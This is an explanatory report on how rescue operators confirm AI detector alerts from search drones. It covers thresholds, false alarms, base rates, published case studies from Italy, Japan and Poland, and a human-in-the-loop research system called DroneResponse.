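# Human confirmation of AI detections from search drones in disaster response

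## How a search drone, its detector and its operator work together

A search drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a camera over ground where someone may be lost, hurt or trapped. Police forces, fire services and volunteer rescue groups fly them after disasters and when people go missing in forests, mountains and rivers. Often a pilot watches the camera's picture without help from software. In some searches, a detector, which is a program trained on labelled images, marks the places in each picture where a person or a hazard may be. An operator, who directs the drones and usually sits away from the search area, reviews the marks and decides which ones show a real person or hazard.

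The operator's check improves a search only if the operator rejects the detector's false alarms without also rejecting correct detections of the missing person. The operator and detector together must also perform better than a person who looks through all the images unaided.

### From the map to the photograph

A search begins with an estimate of where the missing person is. Hovedredningssentralen's *Nasjonal veileder for redningstjenesten ved søk etter savnet person på land* (2026), the Norwegian rescue coordination centre's national guide to land searches, uses two probabilities. The probability of area is the chance that the person is in a given piece of terrain. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of that terrain would find someone who is there. The chance that the search succeeds is the product of the two, so even a drone with an excellent camera will not find the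 person if it searches the wrong area. Because no single pass is certain to detect a person, Norwegian teams send several kinds of searcher through the same area.

To rank the areas, planners draw a "bike wheel" on the map. Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* explains the method for drone pilots. The hub is a circle around the person's last known position, and its radius is the distance within which searchers found 25% of similar people in past incidents. The rim marks the distance for 75%. The spokes are paths, roads and streams, and cabins and campsites are "reflectors", points worth searching separately. The distances come from a database of more than 50,000 incidents worldwide. Hovedredningssentralen found that some people in Norway turn up much farther away than would be expected from the international data, and advises planners to consider the outer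 areas from the start.

Hansen and Windju (2025) explain in *Integration of drones in Norwegian SAR operations* that the coordination centre has overall responsibility for a Norwegian rescue, while the police lead on the scene. A drone crew must contact the centre before flying. Before entering the operational area, the crew also needs two-way radio contact and a plan that separates the drone from other aircraft by time, area, route or altitude.

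The pilot then takes the drone up to a vantage point and turns it on the spot, panning the camera over the whole area in case the person is in the open. If this finds no one, the pilot flies a systematic pattern: parallel lines over an area, runs along both sides of a trail, or a star of short legs around a cabin. For a thermal camera, which registers heat instead of visible light, Nilsen suggests starting at 100 metres above the ground and 2 to 5 metres a second, with the camera tilted 75 degrees downwards. One pixel then covers about 9 centimetres of ground, so an adult lying down is 18 to 22 pixels long and 5 or 6 pixels wide at the shoulders. Flying lines 50 metres apart at 3 metres a second covers roughly half a square kilometre an hour, not counting time spent turning. Dense vegetation needs two to four passes from different directions, because a tree that hides someone from the south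 may not hide them from the north.

Thermal cameras work day and night, but they can pick out a person only when the person's surface is warmer or colder than the surroundings. A thick sleeping bag hides much of a body's heat. After a sunny day, rocks and tree trunks give off stored heat in the evening and fill the image with bright spots.

A team can collect still photographs and search them later instead of watching live video. Mountain rescue teams in England and Wales combine manual flying with automatic flights, according to the surveyors' magazine Land Journal. Their mapping software turns a search area into a detailed flight path that follows the terrain at a chosen height while the camera takes high-resolution images. This produces a complete record of the ground, but somebody then has to look through a very large number of pictures.

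### From a mark in an image to a rescue team

A person fills a tiny part of an aerial photograph, so the software may cut each photograph into tiles before searching it. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) split a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels into 20 overlapping tiles. The detector draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score, which measures how strongly the image matches what the detector is looking for. The operator sees only the candidates that score above a threshold, which appear as alerts.

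Other programs look for simpler things. Loc8 picks out clusters of pixels in a chosen colour, such as the orange of a missing climber's jacket, according to Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*. To find people under trees, Oliver Bimber's group in Austria combines thermal images from along the flight path as if one very wide lens had taken them, which blurs the leaves until they almost vanish. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the group's autonomous drone found 38 of 42 hidden people across 17 outdoor trials, and that it raised one false alarm on flights along preset routes. The trials were staged, with people known to be in the woods.

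*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a design for river rescue that illustrates what follows an alert. When one of several drones detects a possible victim with a score above the threshold, it raises an alert and starts to follow the object. The drone commander, who is the operator here, looks at the image and confirms the sighting. If branches hide part of the view, the operator can ask for more images from other heights and angles. The incident commander also confirms the sighting and directs rescuers in a boat to the place. The researchers developed the design with firefighters, but the paper reports no measured search results for it.

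A pilot with thermal and colour cameras, a pairing that Nilsen recommends, uses the colour camera to take a closer look at a warm spot in the thermal picture. In a search through stored photographs, the reviewer enlarges the image or sends a drone back. The ground team of rescuers makes the last check by walking, climbing or sailing to the spot. A false alarm wastes seconds if the operator dismisses it on the screen, and perhaps hours if it sends people up a mountainside.

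### How far rescue services use AI detection

Volunteers fly drones in nearly all rescue operations in Norway, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026), a feature in the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. The feature also gives the best-known figure for drone use, nearly 1,500 drone searches involving the Norwegian Red Cross in 2025, but this is probably the organisation's total for missions of every kind. The Red Cross's annual account, *Felles ansvar* (Haile and Meidell, 2026), lists 1,456 search and rescue missions. Of these, 406 were searches for missing people on land, 80 were missions on water, and 905 were to fetch someone on land whose position the volunteers already knew. The 406 land searches give a better sense of the scale of drone searching.

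Most of this flying relies on a pilot's eyes. Nilsen asks police pilots to scan the whole screen, including the edges and corners, because an eye-movement study found that untrained pilots look mainly at the upper centre. Search method matters a lot even without AI. Norwegian police drones had a low success rate during a trial that began in 2019. The police unit then standardised heights, angles and patterns and taught them to pilots, and it noted a significant increase in finds within the first year of national service. Nilsen gives no numbers, and equipment and experience may have improved over the same years.

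The Norwegian volunteers Hansen, Gjersvoll and Halvorsen (2025) write in *Luftredningskommisjonen*, a set of slides produced after an international rescue congress, that Norway has safe pilots, established procedures and good cooperation with crewed aircraft but is rather slow on AI. They write that detection could run on recorded material after the flight, on a distant server that receives live images, on a computer in the field, or inside the pilot's handheld controller. They add that Romania has 17 servers running such analysis nationwide.

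The one American team that Scientific American covers in detail seems to work in a similar way. Chaffee County Search and Rescue–South in Colorado uses drones on about 20% of its missions, and its members watch the camera feeds on two large monitors in a trailer.

Some services use detectors in real searches. *Червен пиксел в снега*, a summary of BBC reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, says that Italian mountain rescuers examined drone photographs by hand until 2023 and have since used AI to go through them in hours; in 2025 the software picked out a dead climber's red helmet on Monviso. The same article credits the Polish program SARUAV with helping to save a 65-year-old man in 2021. *AI dron v akci* (2026), on the Czech news site Novinky.cz, reports that an AI drone in New South Wales found lost hikers within hours. News coverage favours successes, and these reports show only that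 detectors sometimes work in the field, not how often.

### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

A false alarm is an alert where there is nothing to find. A miss is a person or hazard that was in view but that nobody reported. Raising the detector's alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose that a drone brings back 2,000 photographs and exactly one shows the missing person. The detector flags that photograph with probability 90%, and flags each of the other 1,999 with probability 5%. On average it produces about 100 false flags and 0.9 true ones. The chance that any given flag is right is

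0.9 / (0.9 + 99.95) ≈ 0.9%.

Empty photographs outnumber the one showing a person by about two thousand to one, so more than 99% of the alerts an operator gets from a detector that sounds accurate are false. For the same reason, a confidence score of 0.9 on an alert does not mean a 90% chance that a person is there.

The flags still save time. At 15 seconds an image, a reviewer needs 8 hours and 20 minutes for all 2,000 photographs but about 25 minutes for the flagged ones. However, in one search in ten the detector never flags the person, and an operator who sees only flagged photographs cannot correct that miss, however carefully they work.

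The table adds two other thresholds for the same imaginary detector. All the percentages are invented.

| Threshold | Flags the person | Flags an empty photograph | False flags | Review time | Person never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 20% | about 400 | 1 h 40 min | 1 search in 50 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | about 100 | 25 min | 1 search in 10 |
| High | 70% | 1% | about 20 | 5 min | 3 searches in 10 |

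The best row depends on what else the team could do with the time. For a single batch of photographs and a person who may still be alive, the low threshold seems worthwhile because 75 more minutes of looking reduces misses from one in ten to one in fifty. With several drones sending images at once, 400 false flags per batch may be more than one operator can judge. Some designs use two thresholds instead of one, so that weaker detections prompt a further scan before they become full alerts.

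Standard tuning does not settle the matter. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each detector's threshold by maximising the F1 score, a common measure that combines recall (the share of people present that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its marks that are right). Written out, with TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A false alarm lowers the F1 score as much as a miss does. In a rescue, a false alarm may waste 15 seconds while a miss may lead to a death, so a team has good reason to set its detection threshold lower than the one that gives the highest F1 score.

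Even with a sensible threshold, an operator who reviews only the photographs the detector flags may not be more likely to find the person than a reviewer who goes through all 2,000. Let *r* be the chance that the operator recognises the person once the right photograph is on the screen. Under the middle threshold, the detector and operator together find the person with probability 0.9 × *r*. If *r* is 95%, that is about 86%, which is better than a tired reviewer with an 80% chance of finding the person in the full set but worse than a fresh team with a 90% chance. The detector and operator would still finish almost eight hours sooner. Long lists of false alarms may also lower *r*, as operators get used to pressing "no". The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or to overlook what it leaves out, without enough checking.

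The same branch or shadow often obscures a person in two overlapping photographs, so the second photograph helps less than it would if the detector's failures were independent. In that case, it would reduce the chance of missing the person from 10% to 1%. Passes from different directions, like those in the Norwegian search patterns, make the detector less likely to miss the person in both photographs for the same reason.

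Real detectors also lose accuracy outside the test set. For this reason, *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) requires the operator to approve each suspected target. It cites Manzini and Murphy, whose models matched the best published results on benchmark images but, on real search imagery, marked tree limbs and rocks as people and missed victims.

In a preprint, the high-school authors Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested how much bad conditions alone reduce the recall of three types of detector. They added simulated smoke, dust, rain, floodwater, blur and darkness to two public sets of search photographs from clear days. They kept the thresholds set on clear images, because a team in the field commits to a threshold before a mission. On one of the sets, rain reduced recall by at most 11%. The strongest darkening, which leaves about one twentieth of the light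 and which they compare to a dim dusk, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both sets. In 300 real night photographs from drones, 2 of the 759 people were detected.

An image's appearance was a poor guide to how well the detector performed on it. Heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet one detector still found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. The severity levels are synthetic and are not matched to particular disasters. The light model is also for ordinary cameras, so the collapse in detection in darkness does not apply to the thermal cameras that Norwegian crews prefer.

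These failures are hard for an operator to catch because a photograph has no mark whether the detector missed a person or no one was there. They also mislead the planner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an area had a 50% chance of containing the missing person and that a search with a 90% probability of detection finds no one. The chance that the person is there drops to about 9%, and the planner rightly sends the teams elsewhere. But if dusk had in fact reduced the probability of detection to zero, the chance would still be 50%, and the teams would be leaving the most likely place.

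Testing the detector beforehand, in terrain and light similar to those of the search, reduces this danger. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes a field trial in which researchers predicted the progress of a search from the recall they had measured in an earlier experiment. They compared that prediction with the people the detector marked at a confidence score above 0.5, and with people they had labelled by hand. In the first flight of the first mission, predicted and actual detections rose similarly. One flight is limited evidence, but a planner who has measured the detector's recall can at least judge how far to trust a search that finds no one.

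### Which steps wait for a person

A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's decision before taking a step, and on the loop when the system takes the step itself while a person watches and can intervene. These terms describe single steps better than whole systems, since one mission usually mixes the two. In the design by Agrawal and colleagues, a drone with low autonomy asks for confirmation before it starts to follow a suspected victim, while one with high autonomy starts following at once and asks for confirmation as it does so.

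| Step | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the area to search | A person does it | A person does it |
| Fly the pattern and run the detector | Proceeds without waiting | Proceeds without waiting |
| Follow a suspected victim | Waits for the operator | Proceeds; the operator can stop it |
| Treat the sighting as confirmed | Waits for the operator | Waits for the operator |
| Direct the rescue boat to the victim | Waits for the incident commander | Waits for the incident commander |

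Only the middle row differs, and the choice there is fairly easy. Following a floating log for a minute wastes some battery, but a victim in a fast river may drift out of view while the drone waits for an answer. Sending a boat commits people and puts them at risk, so waiting some seconds for confirmation is more worthwhile at that point. The design also lets people change the setting during a mission. For example, an operator might withdraw a drone's permission to act alone in weather its detector wasn't trained for. This addresses false alarms but does little about missed people, because an operator can only confirm a detection after the drone sends an alert.

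A handover is any transfer of control over a drone between the software and a person. One happens when the operator takes over the camera for a closer look, and another when the drone goes back to its search pattern.

### Headsets, and how researchers measure the operator's work

Most operators see alerts on a flat screen, as marks on a video image or a map. Researchers have also built three kinds of headset display. Augmented reality (AR) adds graphics to the wearer's view of the real world, such as a marker over the hillside where a drone has found someone. Mixed reality (MR) anchors the graphics in the surroundings so that the wearer can handle them. For example, a model of the terrain can stay on a table while the wearer walks around it and moves the drones. Virtual reality (VR) replaces the wearer's view entirely. A climber can use AR on a slope, but VR would hide the ground under their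 feet.

Experimenters rely on three instruments to compare such displays. One, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), is a questionnaire about workload, the effort that a task demands. After the task, participants rate its mental, physical and time demands, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The score usually ranges from 0 to 100, and a lower score means less workload.

Agrawal and colleagues summarise the three levels of situation awareness as perceiving the surroundings, understanding why they are as they are, and projecting how they may develop. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where the second drone is, why it stopped and which battery will run out first. The experimenter then scores the answers against the state of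 the simulation, so the result does not depend on how aware people believe they were. The method is limited to the laboratory because it requires pausing the situation.

The System Usability Scale measures how easy people find a system to use. Participants rate how much they agree with ten short statements, and a fixed formula converts their ratings into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage.

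None of the three questionnaires measures how many people were found. An operator may report a light workload because the display is good, or because the detector missed half the victims and left little to review. A study of a search display therefore needs to count misses, false alarms and the operator's responses to each alert, as well as using questionnaires.

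## Sorting photographs after the flight in the Monviso and Wu-Murad searches

The simplest way to combine a detector with human confirmation is to sort the photographs after the drone has landed. Murphy and Manzini (2023), in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, estimate that a wide-area survey produces between 1,000 and 50,000 images. Search teams call looking through them "squinting". The squinters usually sit at a large monitor in a tent or trailer. They may already be tired from the search, and they sometimes overlook objects or leave parts of a picture unexamined.

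In July 2025, Italian rescuers found the body of a climber on Monviso after using software to sort drone photographs. Two years earlier, searchers in Japan had used software the same way to look for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker, but did not find her, even though one of the detectors matched the best published results on a standard test.

### The search for Nicola Ivaldo

Nicola Ivaldo, an orthopaedic surgeon and experienced climber, went into the mountains of Piedmont alone in September 2024 without telling anyone his route. Rescuers had two clues: his car, found at Castello di Pontechianale, and his phone's last signal, sent from somewhere near Monviso or the neighbouring peak, Visolotto. More than 50 people searched for almost a week until the first snow stopped them, according to Infobae's *Así ayuda la IA a ayudar a encontrar personas desaparecidas mediante fotos* (2026). Il Piccolo's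 *Ricerca senza esito del dottor Nicola Ivaldo, disperso in Val Varaita* (2024), a local report from three days after he vanished, lists drones, helicopters and dog teams among the resources that had found nothing.

The Italian mountain rescue service (CNSAS) resumed the search the following July, after the snow had melted, and concentrated on 183 hectares on the north side of Monviso. Data from Ivaldo's phone helped the team decide where to send the drones, according to *Misterija nestanka planinara trajala godinu dana* in the Serbian newspaper Kurir. Saverio Isola, one of the two drone pilots, also stressed the value of earlier fieldwork and of studying the routes a climber might have taken.

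El Litoral's *Como un píxel rojo en la nieve* describes how a helicopter set the pilots down high on the mountain. On the morning of 29 July they flew two drones for about five hours, at a height of around 50 metres, and took more than 2,600 high-resolution photographs of cliffs and gullies. That afternoon the software searched the photographs for pixels whose colour or texture did not fit the surrounding rock and snow, and it marked dozens of points.

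Most of those points were false alarms. Isola said the program could react to plastic rubbish or an unusually coloured stone. The rescuers cut the list to three places, one of which contained a red object. Rain and fog then delayed the operation, according to NDTV's *Hiker missing for nearly a year found after AI spots his helmet*. When the weather allowed, the pilots sent a drone back for a closer look and recognised the red object as Ivaldo's helmet. El Litoral dates this second flight to the day after the first. Ivaldo's body lay in a gully, dressed in black and partly covered by snow. A fire brigade helicopter recovered it, and the whole operation took less than three days.

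Most of these details come from reports by Wired and the BBC, in which the rescue service's pilot and spokesman described the search. Later accounts disagree on small points, such as the altitude of the body, which Kurir gives as 3,150 metres and Infobae as 3,250. They agree on the order of events and the division of labour, which matter more here.

### How much the software contributed on Monviso

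People chose the area and flew the drones. After the software sorted the photographs, people reduced dozens of points to three, checked the most promising one from the air and brought the body down. Infobae's *Un algoritmo, miles de fotos y un rescate* (2026) reports Isola's view that expert knowledge remains essential for deciding which places to explore first, because the programs can mark irrelevant objects or "hallucinate" finds.

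The sorting saved time, but probably less than some reports claim. Newser's *AI Helps Rapidly Crack Yearlong Mystery in Alps*, which summarises Wired, says that people might have needed weeks or months to review every frame. At 15 seconds a photograph, the rate assumed in the earlier example, one reviewer would finish 2,600 photographs in just under 11 hours. Two full working weeks would allow nearly two minutes for each photograph, a reasonable pace for someone looking for a small object in shadowed rock. Two months would allow more than seven minutes, which seems excessive. Several reviewers could also share the work.

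It is harder to judge whether the software detected something that people would have missed. The rescuers emphasised that it picked out the red of the helmet even though the helmet was in shadow. Software could plausibly have an advantage here, since it examines the last photograph in the same way as the first, but nobody gave the same photographs to human reviewers for comparison. Axios' *Lost in the wild?* (2025), which also mentions the Monviso search, quotes David Kovar of NASAR, an American search and rescue association, as saying that AI can process imagery faster and "more accurately than humans". The Monviso search supports his claim about speed but doesn't test his claim about accuracy.

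Several changes besides the use of AI could help explain why the search succeeded in 2025 after failing in 2024. The snow had melted, and the rescuers concentrated on a small area and photographed it systematically. The service had also spent the previous year and a half improving the software's recognition of colours and shapes, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. The same software could not have found the helmet if snow had covered it or if the rescuers had photographed the wrong gully.

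The second flight was a sensible way to confirm the detections. The pilots had to spend some time and wait for the weather, but climbing steep ground to check a piece of plastic would have put rescuers at risk. With a system that lets people confirm detections during the flight, the drone could have taken the closer picture immediately. Ivaldo had been missing for ten months, so the delay did no harm. If he might still have been alive, the team would have had a much stronger reason to send people towards all three places at once.

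### Two detectors in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Wu-Murad, who was 60, disappeared on 10 April 2023 while walking a mountainous stretch of trail in southern Nara. The local authorities searched for three days with 26 police officers, helicopters and dogs. They decided against using drones because dense trees hid most of the ground. Her family then brought in private teams from the United States, whose drone pilots filmed and photographed the area between 23 April and 15 May. The teams examined the footage and photographs by eye and with Loc8, the colour-search program, and found no sign of her. On 3 May the family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, to which Murphy and Manzini belong, for help.

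*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes the analysis that followed. The researchers had 128 photographs and 243 videos, 98.9 gigabytes in all. They took two frames from each second of video, which together with the photographs gave them 18,759 images. A single reviewer spending 15 seconds on each image would have needed 78 hours.

One of their two methods, the RX spectral classifier, looks for unusual colours and contains no model of a person. Each pixel has a colour **x**, which consists of three numbers for red, green and blue. The program calculates how far that colour lies from the average colour **μ** of the picture, using the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

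*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

The matrix **Σ** describes how much the colours in the picture vary and how they vary together, so the distance depends on the setting. A green jacket is far from the average in a picture of a snowfield but close to it in a forest. The program marks a pixel as anomalous if a distance that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 pixels.

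Each image still had more than a million pixels after the researchers shrank it to 1,024 by 1,024, so about 100 pixels would pass the test by chance alone. Nearly every image did contain some anomalous pixels. The researchers therefore grouped neighbouring anomalies into clusters and discarded any cluster smaller than 209 pixels. They also discarded images with no remaining clusters or more than four. Reviewers looked at all 5,234 images that were left and passed none to the search teams.

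These filters made the review possible, but they could also have removed evidence. If a person fills a square of 64 by 64 pixels in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000, that area measures about 16 by 22 pixels after shrinking, or some 360 in all. The body fills only part of the area, and branches or mud may hide much of the body, so the visible clothing could easily fall below 209 pixels. A hiker's belongings scattered over a slope might have produced more than four clusters, and the program would then have discarded the photograph before anyone looked at it.

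The other method was a person detector, a neural network called EfficientDET. The researchers trained it on HERIDAL, a public set of aerial photographs of wild terrain in which people had drawn a box around each person. They first trained a version quickly, to get results to the search teams soon, and then trained it for about twice as long. The longer-trained version flagged images with a confidence score of at least 60%. It flagged 1,377 of the 18,759 images in about four and three-quarter hours.

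People reviewed all the flagged images and sent four to the ground teams. None of the four appears to show a person, but each contains something odd that the reviewers could not immediately explain. The family ended the private search on 30 May, and Wu-Murad was still missing when the researchers published their results.

### Why the HERIDAL score did not carry over

After the search, the researchers tested both versions of the person detector on HERIDAL's test photographs. The better version found 91.4% of the people, and 82.8% of its boxes were correct. Its average precision was 91.5, statistically indistinguishable from the best published score of 91.7. Average precision summarises how precision changes as the score threshold falls and the detector finds more people. It is higher when the detector scores real people above other objects, but a search team cannot use it to choose a threshold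 for its own photographs.

The hurried version did far worse, finding only 61.4% of the people in the test photographs, even though the conditions were favourable. The researchers used it to prepare their first results for the search teams, before anyone had measured its performance on the test set. The scores also depend on the rules for deciding when a box is correct. Under an older and more general set of rules, the better version's average precision drops from 91.5 to 80.1.

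In the Japanese images, the detector often mistook branches, bushes and rocks for people, and it sometimes marked the red and green fringes that a lens produces near the edge of a picture. It also routinely missed members of the search team. Manzini and Murphy do not give a recall figure for the field images, but the searchers provide an unplanned test because they were certainly in the pictures. They were neither injured nor buried under leaves, so a detector that could not reliably find them was unlikely to do better with someone lying under a tree.

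The people shown in public image sets are part of the explanation. They often wear clean, bright clothes, stand in the open or on a trail, and hold the drone's controller. Missing people tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground, and rescuers often find them covered in mud. A detector trained on the public images therefore learns features that missing people often lack.

Some image sets also leave out backpacks and clothing, or include them as examples that the detector should learn to ignore. This can be disastrous in a search, although it is logical for a test of person detection, since a backpack is not a person. Ivaldo's black clothes and the snow on his body would have made him difficult to recognise as a person, and the rescuers found him because the software looked for odd colours and marked his helmet. A detector that had learned to ignore equipment might not have flagged that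 photograph.

Detection also depends on how large a person appears in the picture and on the camera's angle. The average box around a person in HERIDAL is 64 pixels wide and high, with a standard deviation of 23. From twice the height, the same person would fill a box of 32 pixels. During training, the researchers resized the pictures by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.1, which covers only modest changes in height. In Japan, pilots flew high over riverbeds and farmland, and low among the trees with the camera at an angle, and their cameras recorded at several resolutions. Most training photographs for search detectors are taken looking straight down, so detecting people from the side is a different task.

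People also appeared far more often in the detector's training images than they would in a search. When the training program cut a piece from a HERIDAL photograph with people in it, the piece had at least a 50% chance of containing one of them. In the field, almost every piece of every image was empty, so even a small error rate on empty ground would make most detections false alarms, as in the earlier base-rate example.

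A simpler possible reason Wu-Murad wasn't found is that she was not in any of the images. Murphy and Manzini mapped the flights whose locations they knew and found no sign of complete coverage. Much of the area is steep cliffs, and trees hid most of the rest. The failed search is therefore weak evidence about whether either method would have found her if she had been visible. The detector's failure to flag searchers is better evidence against it.

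### Taking photographs that a detector can use

Based on the search, Murphy and Manzini advise teams that expect to use a detector to take still photographs instead of video, record where each was taken, and let the drone fly an automatic pattern that covers the whole area. The camera should point straight down. Flying around midday reduces shadows. The pilot should fly at a height where people appear about as large as they do in the detector's training pictures. In hilly country, this means dividing the slope into roughly level steps and flying each at the same height above the ground.

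Some of this advice is meant to help the human reviewer. If neighbouring photographs overlap by 60%, every point on the ground appears in at least two of them, so a reviewer who is unsure about a mark can check it from a slightly different position. Mapmakers use more overlap, but that drains the batteries sooner. Photographs taken from directly above suit the detector, but they make confirmation more difficult because people find them harder to interpret than photographs taken at a slant.

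The trees in Nara would have obstructed the drones' view however well the teams flew. The Austrian method of combining thermal images to see through leaves depends on a warm body, and the private drone teams began searching nearly two weeks after Wu-Murad disappeared. Search teams seldom use thermal cameras once they presume the missing person is dead.

The wilderness field trial of 2025 and Vinaykumar and Kamasani's 2026 tests in simulated bad conditions make it easier to predict when a detector will fail, but benchmarks still differ from the field. Manzini and Murphy's complaint about the people in the image sets still applies, because adding dust to a photograph of someone in clean clothes does not show what an injured hiker under a tree looks like.

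### A man found alive in Poland

Conditions were much better in a Polish search in June 2021. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, who had suffered a stroke the day before, left his home in the village of Cergowa one afternoon and did not return. A neighbour last saw him in a meadow, apparently walking home. His family raised the alarm at 23:30, and mountain rescuers reached the village around midnight.

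Two flights along the roads with a thermal camera did not find the missing man, and neither did a third flight, which took ordinary photographs at dawn. Around midday, the team began photographing larger blocks of land and then analysed the pictures with SARUAV, a program that uses a neural network to find people. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) describes the search in detail. Three of its five authors worked for the company that makes SARUAV, and the other two worked for mountain rescue services.

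The program runs on a laptop, so the team doesn't have to send pictures to a distant server. It cuts each photograph into pieces of 640 by 640 pixels and looks for people in each piece. The analyst then sees a map with a yellow pin wherever the program has found something that resembles a person. A list beside the map gives the coordinates and the names of the matching photographs, and an enlarged view of the object appears below the list. The analyst confirms or rejects each hit, and the program produces a report for the rescuers.

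Niedzielski and colleagues recorded how long each step took for the four flights that they analysed.

| Start of flight | Photographs | Hits | Computing time | Analyst's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:59 | 133 | 4 | 1 min 59 s | 16 s |
| 13:26 | 121 | 32 | 1 min 50 s | 2 min 15 s |
| 13:42 | 308 | 22 | 4 min 11 s | 1 min 44 s |
| 14:52 | 220 | 23 | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 2 s |

The man was among the 32 hits from the second of these flights. The analyst spent an average of less than five seconds on each hit, and a little over six minutes on all 81. The work on the 782 photographs took 28 minutes, including copying files. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each photograph would need more than three hours. Rescuers reached the man and found him in stable condition.

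These are probably the best published figures on how little work confirmation can require. The list of hits was short, the analyst could enlarge each object, and the photographs were sharp enough to settle most cases at a glance. The drone photographed the man before 13:40, but his picture then sat on a memory card or a computer for more than four and a half hours before the program found him at 18:21. Getting the right photographs onto the analyst's screen sooner could have saved hours, whereas a faster detector could have saved only a minute or two because the analysis of that flight took under six minutes.

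A person might also have found him without the software. One reviewer could have looked through the 121 photographs from that flight in about half an hour. Niedzielski and colleagues argue that speed probably helped to save him, because only 54% of lost people with Alzheimer's survive after 24 hours outdoors. That is a good reason to search quickly, but it does not show how much the detector sped up the search.

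The setting suited SARUAV, whose makers recommend daylight flights over open country, with heavy overlap between photographs and a resolution of 2 centimetres per pixel or finer. According to Murphy and Manzini, the man was in the open in a normal posture, whereas Wu-Murad was probably injured and covered with dirt and leaves. SARUAV later helped searchers find a body in the Austrian Alps, Infobae reports.

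In its makers' own tests, SARUAV found 67 of 70 people on ten flights. That result is not directly comparable with the HERIDAL scores, because the makers counted a person as found if the program marked them in at least one of several overlapping photographs, while a HERIDAL test scores each labelled person in each photograph separately. Five of the test flights covered mixed forest, and on at least four of them the trees had no leaves. The makers do not list false alarms for these tests, so the real search, with its 81 hits, gives a better idea of the analyst's workload.

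### Published successes and unpublished failures

In 2023, Murphy and Manzini could find only three real searches in which a team had used this kind of image analysis to look for missing people. The Polish team succeeded, but the attempts after the 2015 Blanco River floods in Texas and in the search for Wu-Murad failed. By then, researchers had trained at least 19 detectors on the three main public image sets.

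One success in three is an unreliable estimate of the success rate. Murphy co-wrote the reports on both failures, and employees of SARUAV's maker co-wrote the report on the success. If her group had not published its failures, the scientific record would contain only the success. Other teams may have tried similar software, found no one and published nothing, since most rescuers have no reason to write a paper about an unsuccessful search.

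A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of searches in which the software finds the person, *a* the share of successes that somebody publishes, and *b* the share of failures that somebody publishes. The proportion of successes among the published cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Readers cannot work out a success rate from any collection of cases whose failures go unreported at an unknown rate. In an invented example, suppose that the software succeeds in 10% of searches, and that teams publish 80% of successes and 5% of failures. Successes then make up 64% of the published cases. They would also make up 64% if the software succeeded in 50% of searches and teams published 80% of successes and 45% of failures.

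News coverage adds to the problem by simplifying the successes. In the Polish search, the algorithm produced 81 hits that an analyst had to sort, but pbu2020.eu, a website describing the cross-border project that bought the rescuers' drones, says that the algorithm "unerringly selected" the photograph of the missing man. Coverage of Monviso has a similar gap. According to Kurir, the Italian service had been using its software for about a year and a half before it found Ivaldo. Readers could judge the software better from the number of searches in that period that ended without a find than from another account of the red helmet.

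Individual successes are still useful evidence. The Polish case shows that a detector and an analyst can sort hundreds of photographs in minutes and find a living person. The Monviso search shows that a colour detector can pick out a small piece of equipment on a mountainside, and that people can reduce dozens of marks to a few places worth visiting. Both accounts describe conditions that another team could try to reproduce. But a rescue service can't use either account to estimate how often the software will find a missing person, or to lower the probability that the person is in an area after the software finds no one there.

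To estimate that, services would have to record every search in which they use a detector, including the area photographed, the threshold, the number of marks and the time people spent checking them. They could learn from failures whenever someone later found the missing person by other means. If the place was outside the photographs, the planning was at fault or the drones had not covered enough ground. If the person was visible but unmarked, the detector had missed them. If the detector had marked the person and a reviewer had clicked past, human confirmation had failed. No published account of these three searches includes a measure of how often that happens. Manzini and Murphy have released their images and models, so if anyone ever finds Wu-Murad, researchers will still be able to check which of these failures occurred in the Nara search.

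## DroneResponse, a system that asks for confirmation in flight

In the Polish search, nobody examined the photograph of the missing man for more than four and a half hours. DroneResponse, a research system from the University of Notre Dame, avoids that delay by running a detector on each drone during the flight. The operator gets an alert while the drone is still close enough to take another picture of the person.

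The researchers developed the system with firefighters in the neighbouring city of South Bend. An undated listing from the Notre Dame IDEA Center, *DroneResponse*, rates the technology as an experimental proof of concept, level 3 on a readiness scale that runs to 9. The group has flown its drones outdoors, but the river rescue described here is a scenario that Agrawal and colleagues had not yet built into the working system when they published it in 2020.

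### From the alert to the boat

In the river scenario, a drone follows a possible victim without waiting for permission unless its autonomy is set low. It also notifies the other drones. A boat leaves only after both the drone commander and the incident commander, who runs the whole rescue, have confirmed the sighting.

The drone commander judges the image, confirms that the drone should keep following what it has detected, and checks that it has enough battery. Once the sighting is confirmed, the commander also recalls the other drones.

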